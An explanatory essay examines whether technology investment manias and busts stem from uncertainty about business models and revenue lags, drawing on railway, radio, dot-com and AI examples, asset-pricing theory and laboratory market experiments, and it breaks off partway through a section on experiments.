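# Do investment manias happen because investors fund technologies before anyone knows how they will make money?

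## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

A technology mania is a period in which prices of, and investment in, one new technology rise quickly and many new investors join in. Britain had one in railways in the 1840s. The United States had one in radio in the 1920s and another in internet companies in the late 1990s, and many economists suspect that artificial intelligence is going through one now. By this definition, investors in a mania may turn out to be right, but a bust often follows, meaning a large fall in the technology's share prices or in the money going into it. The historian Liaquat Ahamed, who has written a book on the railway crash of 1873, describes the usual course in Fortune (2026): speculative money floods in, companies build too much, and the boom ends when "euphoria collides with a disappointing reality".

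One popular explanation attributes both the boom and the bust to investors funding technologies before anyone knows how they will make money. In its strongest form, it holds that people can see early on that a technology matters, as anyone who rode a train in 1840 or used a web browser in 1996 could, but not which companies will end up with the profit. With no record of earnings to check a price against, investors pay for a story about future earnings, and because no facts yet rule any story out, companies can raise money on several incompatible stories at once. The money goes into track, warehouses or data centres. Then revenue comes late, or it comes on time and goes to somebody else. Investors stop believing, prices fall, and companies that lived on new funding run out of it, even though the technology itself may work perfectly well throughout.

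*Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch's history of investment in new technologies, opens with a very clear case, the online toy shop eToys. In February 2000 the stock market valued eToys at $7.7 billion, 35 percent more than the store chain Toys "R" Us. eToys had revenue of $30 million in all of 1999, an amount Toys "R" Us could take in a day. The chief executive of eToys said the company was losing money on purpose to build its brand. A common theory among internet companies at the time was that a company should get big first, and then costs would drop and profits would follow. The shares fell from $86 to nine cents, and eToys closed in March 2001. Shoppers did move online. Toys "R" Us later failed too, but Goldfarb and Kirsch note that it was hurt by competition from general retailers such as Amazon and Walmart, not from specialists like eToys.

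People who hold versions of this view disagree more than they seem to. For Goldfarb and Kirsch, uncertainty about who will profit is one of four things that raise the odds of a bubble. The others are pure plays (companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the technology) whose shares investors can buy, stories that lead investors to share the same beliefs, and novice investors. In *Technology Bubbles* (2025), the economist Paul Krugman emphasizes who keeps the gains. Enthusiasts in the 1840s were right about railways, he argues, but a technology can transform an economy without enriching the companies that lead it. Hubert Horan, in American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble*, argues that investors deliberately engineered the AI boom in pursuit of an enormous stock-market flotation. He adds that railways, telecoms and housing, unlike AI, all had a proven business logic before their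 busts.

That last point should bother anyone who wants a single explanation for every mania. If Horan is right about railways, an unproven business model is what sets AI apart from earlier busts, so it can hardly be what caused them. (Horan also held that language models had nearly stopped improving. Events have overtaken that, but his point about history doesn't depend on it.)

Smith (2025), in *The AI bust scenario that no one is talking about*, distinguishes three ways an investment in a technology can go wrong. Few people may turn out to want the technology, as in his example of virtual reality. It may pay off only after the debts fall due, as happened with American railways in 1873. Or it may work and spread fast while competition keeps its sellers' margins thin, as with airlines. The explanation examined here covers the second and third cases but not the first, because a bust in a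 technology that few people wanted can be explained without a theory about business models.

### Revenue, profit and value

A business model is the way a company makes money from a technology: who pays, for what, and at what margin. American radio in the early 1920s had several business models, none of them settled. Goldfarb and Kirsch recount that department stores put on broadcasts to draw shoppers, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) broadcast to sell radio sets, and privately financed stations filled the airwaves. Radio plainly worked, but nobody knew whether the great profits would come from programmes, sets or transmitting equipment. This is business-model uncertainty, which is different from doubt about whether the technology works.

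Revenue is what customers pay, and profit is what remains after costs. In a sample income statement from staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, a company with an operating profit of $375,000 pays $7,000 in interest and $77,000 in tax, leaving $291,000. Cash flow is the money that moves in and out, and it can differ considerably from profit. FINRA's *Using Financial Statements to Evaluate Investment Opportunities* warns that even a profitable company can run short of cash for its bills. The difference matters most when a company has to build something before it can earn revenue. A company that pays $100 million for a line of track with a ten-year life may record a cost of only $10 million a year, even though it has already paid the full $100 million. The revenue lag is the time between making such an investment and earning enough from it to cover its cost.

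The fundamental value of a share is the value today of all the cash it will ever pay its owners. Later payments are worth less today, and how much less depends on the discount rate, which is the yearly return investors require. At a discount rate r, a payment of C due in t years is worth C/(1+r)^t now. At 8 percent, $100 due in five years is worth about $68, and $100 due in ten years about $46. So if investors learn that a payment will come five years later than they thought, it loses about a third of its value, even if their original estimate was reasonable.

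The Chicago Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, distinguishes between two meanings of "bubble". Economic theorists use the word for a price above fundamental value, while the everyday meaning describes only the path of prices, a large rise followed by a large fall. *Bubbles* (Brunnermeier 2008) gives the usual reason people pay more than fundamental value, which is that they expect to sell to somebody else for even more.

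Some researchers depart from the theorists' definition. In *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026) define a bubble as a large boom that a crash then reverses, because comparing prices with fundamental value would require a model of what the shares were worth. Goldfarb and Kirsch define a bubble as a boom and bust that came with an influx of novice investors and an identifiable story. They also list novices and stories as causes, so a finding that bubbles coincide with influxes of novices would be partly true by definition. Business-model uncertainty is the safer factor to test because it is not in their definition.

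### Why a crash does not prove a bubble

A share in RCA cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Goldfarb and Kirsch ask whether the buyers of 1929 were fools or had made a sensible estimate of RCA's future earnings that turned out too high. They concede that the two look the same in hindsight.

A reasonable bet can look bad afterwards. Suppose a new company has one chance in ten of being worth $1,000 a share in a few years and nine chances in ten of being worth nothing. Ignoring the discount rate, $100 is a fair price, but an investor who pays it will lose everything nine times out of ten. If a whole industry of such companies depended on the same unknown, their shares would probably all crash together, even though none had been overpriced.

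People can also mistake a lasting price rise for a bubble. Shares in the Casa di San Giorgio, a Genoese financial institution, doubled in 1602. Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, writes that the rise looks like a bubble to the modern eye, but the shares did not fall back to their old level until 1683. In *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman 2026), the economist Jason Furman recalls calling Tesla a bubble in April 2017, when its market value passed those of Ford and General Motors although it was building fewer than 100,000 cars a year. The shares have since risen about 2,000 percent, and Furman thinks no collapse now could make his 2017 call correct.

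The shape of a price chart is not enough to identify a bubble. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that widely used statistical tests give false alarms when a new technology is changing the fundamentals. To show that a price was too high, one has to know what buyers could reasonably have expected at the time, and for a company with no earnings that is close to guesswork. Most of the explanation doesn't depend on showing this, because manias and busts are visible in prices and spending, whatever the fundamental value was.

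### Three claims that can come apart

The explanation bundles together three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

1. The uncertainty claim: business-model uncertainty makes a mania more likely.
2. The lag claim: among booms, or among companies within a boom, a longer revenue lag means a likelier or deeper bust.
3. The trigger claim: the bust begins when expected revenue fails to arrive.

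People often confuse uncertainty about how an investment will make money with the lag before it pays back. Everybody knows how a toll bridge will make money, but it may still take fifteen years to cover its cost. A website can earn some revenue in its first month while its owners have no settled idea of what its main business will be.

Not knowing who will profit from a new technology can keep investors out as well as draw them in, and evidence is needed to tell which effect is stronger. In mid-1879, three years after Alexander Graham Bell first demonstrated the telephone, the National Bell company sold shares with a face value of $100 for $50 each. Even Bell's own circle did not know how to build a profitable business on the device, and Western Union, the leading telegraph company, was threatening to compete. Then the two companies settled their dispute and agreed to stay out of each other's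 business. Within months, the last of the same shares sold for $600. Goldfarb and Kirsch cannot say which worry had held the first buyers back, and one company proves little, but in this case the rush for shares came when a large uncertainty went away.

The lag claim is easy to test unfairly, because a bust can itself delay revenue. Companies that lose their funding stop building and selling. eToys never earned enough to cover its costs, but it also had no chance to try after 2001. If a researcher measures the lag afterwards, by when each company became profitable, the failures will all have long lags and the claim will look true even if late revenue had nothing to do with the bust. A fair test would use information available before prices fell, such as revenue at the peak or the date by which the company had told investors to expect a profit.

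Bernstein and Cummings (2026) state the trigger claim as a forecast in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*: if AI spending keeps outrunning profits, investors will gradually realise that the promised profits are taking too long, and share prices and investment will fall. For a past bust to fit this claim, news about revenue would have to come before the drop and fall short of what investors expected. If nobody expected a company to earn anything until 2005, then earning nothing in 2000 would not count as disappointing news.

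Other triggers are possible. In the crash of 1720, according to Goetzmann's joint research, the British government's enforcement of a law against unauthorised companies set off a fall in insurance shares that spread to the big trading companies. Krugman (2026), in *After the Bubble Bursts*, compares the start of a bust to the cartoon coyote who runs off a cliff and falls once he looks down. The comparison is apt, but it doesn't explain why investors look down on one day rather than another, which the trigger claim is meant to explain.

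### Why the famous busts are not enough

Nearly everyone who argues about this cites the same few episodes. Goldfarb and Kirsch explain the problem with an example about racehorses. Suppose someone studies every winner of the Triple Crown, the three great American races for young horses, and finds that most of them ate more oats and grain than vegetables. Trainers should change their horses' feed only if the losers ate differently, and the losers may have eaten oats too. Similarly, we can't learn anything from a list of busts in which companies had little revenue until we know how many booms with equally little revenue ended without a bust. Goldfarb and Kirsch could find no earlier study that systematically compared speculative episodes with cases where speculation might have broken out but did not, so they assembled 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, some with bubbles and some without.

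Goetzmann makes a related argument about share prices in general, that people overestimate how often booms lead to crashes because they remember the crashes. It is as important for investors to know about the bubbles that did not burst as about those that did.

For the lag claim, the comparison looks like this, with each letter standing for a number of booms:

| | Bust followed | No bust followed |
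|---|---|---|
| Revenue absent at the peak | A | B |
| Revenue already present at the peak | C | D |

The claim requires A/(A+B), the share of booms without revenue that ended in a bust, to be larger than C/(C+D), the same share for booms with revenue. Famous busts supply only A and C, so they aren't enough to calculate either share. Suppose there are ten famous busts, eight of them without revenue. If forty other booms did not end in a bust, and thirty-two of those also had no revenue, then the bust rate is 8 in 40 without revenue and 2 in 10 with it. Both rates are 20 percent, so in this example booms without revenue were no more likely to end in a bust.

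The same table can be used to compare companies within a single boom. It can also test the uncertainty claim if researchers sort technologies by whether their business model was clear at the start and count manias instead of busts. Testing the trigger claim requires dates, which this kind of table doesn't provide. In every case, before looking at the outcomes, researchers have to define what counts as revenue and what size of price fall qualifies. Otherwise, they could far too easily reclassify cases that don't fit the claim.

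A difference between the rows could still have another cause. In Goldfarb and Kirsch's racehorse example, owners who feed their horses more oats may also live further north, and the cold may be what makes the horses fast. Similarly, companies without revenue tend to be young and to depend on outside funding, and either trait could make them fail when markets fall, regardless of how much their customers would soon have paid.

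## Economic theory: how unknown future profits can raise prices and then lower them

Economists have found several ways in which not knowing a company's future profits can raise its share price, even though most people would offer less for a used car if they couldn't look at the engine. The simplest can be explained with arithmetic alone.

Suppose a share will pay a dividend D next year, the dividend will then grow at a rate g for ever, and investors require a yearly return of r. The value of the share is

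price = D / (r − g)

A share with a dividend of $1, a required return of 10 percent and growth of 6 percent is worth $1/(0.10 − 0.06), or $25. Now suppose investors know only that growth is equally likely to be 3 percent or 9 percent. The average is still 6 percent, but the share is worth about $14 at 3 percent and $100 at 9 percent, which average about $57. Uncertainty has more than doubled the price without any mistake by investors. Because growth compounds, three extra points of growth add $75 to the value, while three fewer points remove only about $11.

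Nearly all of the effect comes from the extreme case. If growth is equally likely to be 5 or 7 percent, the average value is less than $27. A price that depends on an extreme case is also fragile. If news lowers the chance of 9 percent growth from 50 to 40 percent, the value drops from $57 to $49, even though the company has made every payment.

A rise in the discount rate can lower prices as much as bad news can. An asset that pays $10 a year forever, starting in one year, is worth $125 at a discount rate of 8 percent and $100 at 10 percent, a fall of 20 percent. If the payments start in eleven years instead, the value is about $58 at 8 percent and $39 at 10 percent, a fall of about 33 percent. The forecast of the payments doesn't change in either case. So a longer revenue lag can mean a deeper bust, consistent with the lag claim, even if the revenue arrives on schedule and the trigger claim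 is therefore false.

### Uncertain profits and the Nasdaq

In *Stock Valuation and Learning about Profitability*, the finance economists Pástor and Veronesi (2002) applied the arithmetic of uncertain growth to young companies. Such companies often pay no dividends, and no company grows at 9 percent forever, so their model uses book value (the shareholders' stake as the accounts record it) and assumes that competition eventually ends unusual profits. A company with $1 million of book value that grows by 10 percent a year has $2.59 million after ten years. If it is equally likely to grow by 5 or 15 percent a year, it will have either $1.63 million or $4.05 million, an average of $2.84 million. Uncertainty now raises the average by only about a tenth.

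If this is right, shares should become cheaper relative to book value as a company ages, because investors learn how profitable it really is. *Learning in Financial Markets*, a survey of this research by Pástor and Veronesi (2009), reports this pattern: the median American company is worth 2.25 times its book value at one year old and 1.25 times at ten. Pástor and Veronesi found that the link between age and price remained after they took later returns and later profits into account. This suggests that excessive optimism about young companies is not the whole explanation, since it should lead their shares to do badly later.

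The most famous case is the Nasdaq, the exchange that listed most American technology companies. Its index rose from 1,114 in August 1996 to a record close of 5,049 on 10 March 2000, then fell back to 1,114 in October 2002. At the peak, Nasdaq companies together were worth 8.55 times their book value. Other economists had objected that internet companies would have to grow implausibly fast to justify their prices. Pástor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, replied that these economists were treating growth as known. Suppose a share costs 50 times its dividend and investors require a return of 20 percent. If growth is certain, it has to be 18 percent to justify that price. If growth could fall anywhere in a range with a standard deviation of four percentage points, an average of about 13 percent is enough.

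This answer is less reassuring than it looks because it depends on a range that extends to 19.99 percent, just below the discount rate, where the formula breaks down and the price becomes infinite. About three-fifths of the share's value comes from the most favorable 7 percent of cases.

Their full model avoids the problem by assuming that competition will end Nasdaq's extra profits after twenty years on average. Suppose investors expected Nasdaq companies to earn three percentage points a year more on their book value than companies on the older exchanges, and required shares in general to return three points more than safe bonds. If investors had been certain about those profits, Nasdaq would have been worth 4.87 times book value. To justify the actual ratio of 8.55, their uncertainty about the extra profits had to have a standard deviation of 3.38 points a year. Pástor and Veronesi tested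 whether that much uncertainty was plausible by comparing the model's price volatility with Nasdaq's. With this uncertainty, the model produces annual volatility of about 47 percent, while actual volatility was 41 percent in March 2000 and 47 percent over the whole year. Without any uncertainty, the model produces only about 25 percent.

The match is close, but prices would also swing violently if excited amateurs were setting them, so it doesn't show whether the market was rational or foolish. Pástor and Veronesi claim only that the prices can be explained without assuming investors were irrational, not that investors were fully rational.

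Amazon shows how far the argument has to stretch. It traded at 88 times book value after a year in which it had lost more than its entire book value. To justify the price, investors had to expect it to earn ten points a year more than ordinary companies. Even then, the median forecast in the model leaves Amazon with less book value after fifteen years than it had in 1999. Its price depended on the small chance of an enormous success. (For Yahoo, the model implies a chance of one in 152 that it would be more profitable over the next twelve years than Microsoft had been over the previous twelve.)

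In this account the bust comes from disappointing profits. Investors who are very unsure about future profits change their minds a lot when news arrives, and Nasdaq's return on book value fell from 9 percent in 1999 to minus 3 percent in 2000. By a rough calculation, this drop should have lowered the ratio of market value to book value from 6.9 to 3.4 over the year, and the ratio fell to 3.5. This is good evidence that disappointing profits triggered the bust, but yearly figures can't show whether profits fell before prices did. Some losses were clearly a result of the crash. JDS Uniphase, for example, lost more than $50 billion in 2001, mostly by writing down the value of companies it had bought.

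### A bust in which revenue disappoints nobody

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, described a different kind of boom and bust. In their model, an economy has an established way of producing things. Somebody invents a new technology that could raise or lower productivity, and nobody knows by how much. Converting the whole economy at once would be reckless, but a small trial would do no harm, so investors set up a few small companies to use the technology and watch how they do. If the results are good enough, the whole economy adopts the technology and can't go back.

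While the trial is small, investors have only a little money in the new companies and would lose little if the companies failed, so they demand no extra return for the risk. Uncertainty therefore raises the price of these shares, as it did in the growth formula.

Then good results come in, and investors expect larger profits, which pushes prices up. But they also see that everything they own may soon depend on this technology. If it turns out worse than it looked, everybody will get poorer at the same time, and owning a range of shares won't protect them. Investors demand extra return for this risk, so the discount rate rises, which pushes prices down. Early in the process, higher expected profits have the larger effect and prices rise, but close to adoption the higher discount rate outweighs them and prices fall.

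The size of the second effect is startling. Compare two economies on the day of decision, one where the technology has just barely proved good enough to adopt and one where it has just barely failed. The new companies can expect almost the same profits in both. In the formula for the logarithm of their market-to-book ratio, uncertainty enters as

- ½A²σ² if the economy does not adopt the technology
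- ½A²(1 − 2γ)σ² if it does

Here σ is the remaining uncertainty about the technology, A grows with the time left for the technology's effects to compound, and γ measures how much investors dislike risk. The paper's simulations set γ at 4, so 1 − 2γ is −7. Uncertainty that added a given amount to the log price now subtracts seven times that amount. With the paper's other baseline numbers, the new companies' shares are worth about 80 percent less if the economy adopts their technology than if it narrowly decides against it.

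In this explanation, the shares fall because the technology has done so well that everyone is about to depend on it. They can fall even if revenue is neither late nor low.

Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 such economies, of which about 2 percent adopted the new technology. In those, the new companies' market-to-book ratio rose and then fell by 2.9 on average, over about five years, and in one in twenty it fell by more than 7.8. Greater uncertainty and faster adoption both made the rise and fall larger. But across all 50,000 economies, investors earned on average exactly the return they had expected. The pattern appears only when someone selects the successful technologies in hindsight. Investors could not have made money by betting on the crash, because they did not know in advance which technologies would succeed.

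The model is less clearly about business models. In its basic version, everything the technology adds to output becomes company profit, so investors are uncertain about how productive the technology is. In another version by Pástor and Veronesi, the gains eventually pass to workers. Prices still rise and fall, though less sharply with the same parameter values.

On this kind of reasoning, doubt about which company will win can't raise the price of a whole industry. If ten companies are competing for a market whose future profits are worth $100 billion today, someone who buys all ten owns $100 billion of profits, whichever companies earn them. The ten together should not look expensive, even if one of them does. Rational investors would pay more for the industry only if they were unsure about its total profit, for example because customers or suppliers might end up with most of the gain.

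### American railways and the internet

If a technology's risk spreads through the economy as adoption approaches, its shares should move more closely with the rest of the market. Economists measure this with beta. A group of shares with a beta of 2 tends to move by 2 percent when the rest of the market moves by 1 percent. Pástor and Veronesi found that Nasdaq's beta, measured against the older exchanges, doubled from 1.0 to 2.0 between 1997 and the middle of 2002. Prices on the older exchanges also became much more volatile. American productivity growth then rose from 1 percent a year in 2002 to 2.5 percent in 2004 and 2005, as in the model, where productivity starts to rise right after adoption.

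They also looked at American railways before the Civil War. In the 1830s and 1840s many people doubted that railways would ever carry heavy freight as cheaply as canals. In the 1850s the network grew from about 9,000 miles to more than 30,000. The beta of railway shares rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to about 1.8 in 1856. Between June 1853 and October 1857 railway shares fell by 58 percent and other shares by 34 percent. These railways were already paying dividends, and investors paid about $25 for each dollar of yearly dividends at the end of 1846 but only $6.50 at the end of 1857. Most of that change was therefore in how much investors would pay for a dollar of dividends, not in whether the railways paid any.

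The railway data are limited, with usable returns for at most five railway shares in any month before 1848. The year 1857 was also bad for other reasons, including embezzlement at a large financial company, the loss of a gold shipment at sea and a string of bank failures, although share prices had started to fall months before the banking panic. About half of the money in American railways in 1850 was borrowed. When an indebted company's shares fall, its debt grows relative to its equity and the shares become riskier, so falling prices may have caused part of the rise in beta.

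The bigger difficulty is that there is no recorded date on which an economy "adopted" the railway or the internet. Pástor and Veronesi chose 1857 and 2002 largely because share prices behaved then as their model predicts. They acknowledge that they are testing the model and the dates together, which makes a good fit easier to get. A study they cite, by Bharath and Viswanathan, is harder to dismiss. It followed 252 traditional companies that launched commercial websites between 1995 and 2004. For companies that did so before March 2000, the risk specific to each company rose, while for those that did so later, the risk they shared with the whole market rose.

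The two explanations of the Nasdaq crash also compete. The 2004 paper attributes most of the fall during 2000 to lower expected profits, while the 2009 paper emphasises a higher discount rate. Both could have contributed, but they can't both account for most of the same fall. The 2009 explanation doesn't involve disappointing profits, so it is unlikely to be complete, given that Nasdaq's return on book value fell to about minus 20 percent in 2001. It does show that when a bust follows a long wait for revenue, the wait did not necessarily cause it.

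Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* concludes from these papers that AI shares will become cheaper relative to earnings or book value as the economic importance of AI becomes clearer. This could happen without a crash, since the price-to-earnings ratio also falls if prices stay flat while earnings grow.

The 2009 model can't explain why companies build too much during a mania, because in it investors put only a negligible amount of money into the new technology before adopting it. Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge this, and note that billions of dollars' worth of optical fibre from the 1990s was still unused when they wrote. They add that irrational behaviour could well have played a part.

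### Paying for the chance to resell

The models so far assume that all investors agree on what a share is worth. Real investors disagree, and the less they know about a company's future business, the more they can disagree. *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* (Harrison and Kreps, 1978) models how this disagreement can affect share prices.

Suppose a share will make one payment, of either $0 or $100, in two years. Two groups of investors both think the odds are even, so both value it at $50 (ignoring the discount rate). Next year the company will launch a trial product, and the groups will interpret the results differently. One group will then value the share at $60 and the other at $40, but nobody knows yet which will be which. Whoever owns the share next year can sell it to the group with the higher valuation for $60. So it is worth paying $60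 for the share today, although no investor now thinks the payment is worth more than $50.

This works only if pessimists can't freely sell short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back later for less. If the group that values the share at $40 could do so, its selling would pull the price back towards the middle. In *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles*, Scheinkman and Xiong (2003) attribute the disagreement to overconfidence, and their model is meant to account for both the high prices and the heavy trading seen in bubbles. At the peak of the dot-com boom, internet companies made up about 6 percent of the value of the American stock market but 20 percent of its trading, according to Xiong (2013) in *Bubbles, Crises, and Heterogeneous Beliefs*.

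The best evidence for this mechanism is a case where the mispricing can be shown without knowing what the business was worth. In early 2000 the electronics company 3Com sold 5 percent of its subsidiary Palm, a maker of handheld organisers, and announced that it would give the rest to its own shareholders. The market then valued 3Com's remaining stake in Palm at $23 billion more than the whole of 3Com. No opinion about Palm's prospects can justify that gap, because anyone who wanted Palm shares could have got them for less by buying 3Com. Traders who spotted the gap struggled at first to borrow Palm shares to sell short. Over the next few months they found shares to borrow, and the gap closed as short selling increased.

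Xiong also describes a bubble with hardly any uncertainty about future payments. Between 2005 and 2008, when Chinese law banned short selling, 18 Chinese companies issued put warrants, which gave the holder the right to sell the company's shares at a fixed price. Share prices then rose so far that most of these rights were almost certain to expire worthless, as anyone could work out from the published prices. Yet in the weeks when a warrant was worth practically nothing, it changed hands more than three times a day on average. Speculation can evidently occur without uncertainty about a business model, even if such uncertainty can add to it.

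When investors disagree, prices can also fall for reasons unrelated to revenue. After an internet company floated its shares, its founders and early backers could not sell theirs until a "lock-up" period ended. The end of a lock-up puts more shares on the market and makes them easier to borrow. *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2006) shows how prices can drop on that day, as those of internet shares did, even though investors know the date in advance and so learn nothing new about profits when it arrives. Many lock-ups ended in early 2000, just as internet shares began to fall.

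Economists disagree about how much of the crash this explains. Xiong, who helped build these models, still thinks the most important cause was probably the failure of so many internet companies to earn anything, together with dwindling cash and perhaps higher interest rates. In their survey, Pástor and Veronesi cite work by Battalio and Schultz, who argue that limits on short selling did not cause the Nasdaq boom.

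### Building too much

A company can know who will pay, and how much, without knowing how many customers there are. Joseph Zeira built a model of booms and crashes on this kind of uncertainty in 1999. Alessandro Barbarino and Boyan Jovanovic developed the model in a 2007 paper on market crashes and applied it to the telecoms industry.

Suppose the market for a new service could turn out to be 100, 200 or 1,000 units, each equally likely, so its expected size is about 433. Companies build capacity for 100 units, sell all of it, and still have customers waiting. The market must then be 200 or 1,000 units, and its expected size rises to 600. It is therefore sensible for companies to build more and for share prices to rise. If the true size is 200, the estimate stays at its peak of 600 until customers run out. It then drops to 200, share prices crash, and any capacity beyond 200 units is useless.

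Here revenue arrives promptly and grows throughout the boom, so anyone who checked whether customers were paying would find nothing wrong. The bust begins with disappointing sales, as the trigger claim says, but the business model is clear all along.

Companies may even overinvest on purpose. In a 2007 model by Timothy Johnson, which Pástor and Veronesi summarise, nobody knows how well a new industry's returns will hold up as it grows, and the most efficient way to find out is to invest more than would make sense if everyone already knew.

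Peter DeMarzo, Ron Kaniel and Ilan Kremer, also in 2007, argued that people may rationally join a boom because their neighbours have, even if they think the investment is a poor one on its own merits. People compete for things in limited supply, such as houses in good areas. If your neighbours own technology shares and you don't, they will outbid you for a house if the technology succeeds. If it fails, they will be poorer and the house will be cheaper. Not investing is therefore risky when everybody else has invested. The theory requires the technology's payoff to be uncertain, but the uncertainty can concern either the business model or the machinery. The theory also gives no reason to expect a longer wait for revenue to make the bust worse.

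### Perez and the idea of a productive bubble

Carlota Perez, an economist who studies innovation, built a theory of history around the gap between funding a technology and using it. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she describes five technological revolutions since the 1770s: the first mechanised factories, railways, steel and electricity, mass production, and information technology. Each starts with an "installation" period led by financiers, who fund many experiments and much new infrastructure. This period ends in a frenzy of speculation and a crash. "Deployment" follows after some years of reform, when the technology spreads through the whole economy and producing goods again matters more than trading shares. Wang and Chen (2026) use her framework to review the AI boom in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, but they call comparisons with earlier booms both useful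 and dangerous.

Perez describes nearly the same order of events as Pástor and Veronesi: a boom, a crash and then widespread use of the technology. But their explanations are opposite. Perez argues that speculators lose touch with reality and that the crash clears the way for widespread use, while Pástor and Veronesi argue that investors fully understand the situation and that prices fall because widespread use has become nearly certain.

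Her account is the closest to the popular explanation and the hardest to test. If the crash separates installation from deployment, widespread use will come after the crash almost by definition. She also identified the five revolutions after they had succeeded, so her list is as one-sided as a list of famous busts.

Supporters of the theory often also conclude that some bubbles are worth having. They argue that companies that build a railway or lay a cable capture only part of its benefit, so cautious investors would build too little, and a mania makes up the shortfall. The track remains even after the investors are ruined. The financial historian Edward Chancellor disagrees, arguing that these supposedly good bubbles do lasting harm.

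The benefits of a mania are easy to count twice. Suppose a company lays cable for $100 million, goes bankrupt, and sells the cable to a rival for $20 million. The rival can now offer cheap service because the first investors bore $80 million of the cost. Society as a whole gains only if the cable is worth more to its users than whatever else the $100 million would have built, and by enough to cover the damage from the bust, such as failed banks and lost jobs. That seems possible for track that carries trains for a century. It is much harder to believe for equipment that wears out or goes out of date within a few years, because little of it may be left to use by the time customers arrive. Even a net gain would not show what caused the mania.

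### What each theory implies about the timing of revenue

Records of when revenue arrived can help distinguish between some of these theories. The strongest evidence against the popular explanation would be a bust in which sales met forecasts until prices fell. Such a bust would count against disappointing profits and overbuilding as causes, but not against a rising discount rate or a large increase in tradable shares.

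| Theory | What investors don't know | What starts the bust | What it implies about revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain growth (Pástor and Veronesi, on Nasdaq) | Average future profits | Profits below expectations | Bad news about profits comes before the fall or along with it |
| Spreading risk (Pástor and Veronesi, on technological revolutions) | How productive the technology is | A higher discount rate as adoption becomes likely | Prices can fall while revenue meets or beats forecasts |
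| Disagreement (Harrison and Kreps; Scheinkman and Xiong) | Whose forecast is right | More shares for sale, easier short selling, or less disagreement | No fixed link, though a long wait leaves more time to disagree |
| Overbuilding (Zeira; Barbarino and Jovanovic) | How large the market is | Capacity overtakes demand | Revenue grows until shortly before the bust, then falls short |
| Relative wealth (DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer) | Whether the technology will pay off | Poor results that hit everyone together | A longer lag need not make the bust worse |
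| Installation and deployment (Perez) | How people will come to use the technology | Share prices lose touch with actual profits | Most of the revenue comes after the bust |

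## Laboratory markets: what happens when the date of payment is changed

Economists can run a small laboratory market many times and change only the date on which its asset pays, which they can't do with the internet boom of the 1990s. The experimenter invents an asset, tells a group of people (usually students) what it will pay and when, and lets them trade it with one another for money they can take home. Because the experimenter sets the fundamental value, anyone can check whether the price was too high. Palan (2010) points out in *Bubbles and Crashes in Experimental Asset Markets* that a test on real share prices also relies on many assumptions about the rest of the market, and if the test fails, any of them could be the reason. An experimenter can hold most of those conditions fixed and repeat the test.

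### A bubble in an asset whose value everyone can work out

Most of this research uses a design from *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988). Participants traded an asset that paid a random dividend at the end of each of fifteen periods and nothing after that. Every share paid the same dividend in a given period, and every trader knew the odds in advance.

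Porter and Smith, in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*, give the usual numbers. The dividend averages 24 cents (for example, because 0, 8, 28 and 60 cents are equally likely). With n dividends still to come, a share is therefore worth

value = $0.24 × n

This comes to $3.60 at the start, $2.40 after five dividends and 24 cents just before the last one. The experimenter tells traders these values, so they don't have to do the multiplication themselves.

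Suppose somebody pays $3 for a share that has five dividends left and is worth $1.20. A buyer who keeps it will get the $3 back only if all five dividends are 60 cents. The chance of that is one in 1,024, so the purchase makes sense only if the buyer plans to sell the share to someone else.

People still make such purchases. Smith and colleagues saw bubbles followed by crashes in 14 of their 22 experiments. According to *On the Ingredients for Bubble Formation* (Oechssler, Schmidt and Schnedler, 2007), prices stayed level or even rose while the asset's value was falling, then crashed towards the end. Many others have repeated the experiment. *A Review of Research into Smith, Suchanek and Williams Markets* covers 33 published articles and 25 working papers.

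In these markets the business model is very clear, and the first revenue arrives within minutes. So these bubbles, like the one in Chinese warrants, can form without uncertainty about the business model. They also don't require a delay before revenue.

### A single payment at the end

If waiting for revenue causes bubbles, an asset that pays nothing until the end should produce more of them. Van Boening, Smith and Wellford (2000), in *Dividend timing and behavior in laboratory asset markets*, tested this in 26 markets. In nine, the asset paid a dividend after every period, in ten it made one payment at the end, and in seven it did both.

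Bubbles were most likely when the asset paid every period, less likely in the mixed markets, and least likely when all the money came at the end, which is the opposite of what the popular explanation implies. Van Boening and colleagues think a single payment makes it easier for traders to form the same expectation. This seems plausible, because a share that will pay an average of $3.60 at the end and nothing before is worth $3.60 in every period, so traders have only one number to remember.

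Changing the payment date complicates the comparison because it also changes how the asset's value moves. The value falls throughout the experiment with regular dividends but stays flat with one final payment, and people may be bad at following a falling value. A team led by Charles Noussair separated the effect of payment timing from that of a falling value by using dividends that averaged zero, so that the asset paid often but its value stayed flat. Oechssler and colleagues report that bubbles still appeared, though less often than with a falling value.

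Regular dividends also give traders more cash to bid with. After ten dividends in the standard design, a share has paid out $2.40 on average and is worth only $1.20, so traders' cash grows as the value of the shares falls. This doesn't happen when the only payment comes after trading ends.

For these reasons, the experiment is weak evidence that regular dividends inflate real share prices. Oechssler and colleagues note that Yahoo, which many people consider a classic bubble stock, had never paid a dividend. The experiment is much better evidence that a late payment is not enough to produce a bubble, at least when everyone knows roughly how much is coming and will still be there to collect it.

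### When somebody else will collect the payment

Hirota and Sunder (2007), in *Price Bubbles Sans Dividend Anchors*, changed that last condition. They ran eleven sessions in which a share paid one dividend, at the end of its life. Investors could hold their shares until the dividend was paid in five of the sessions, but had to leave the market before it was paid in the other six.

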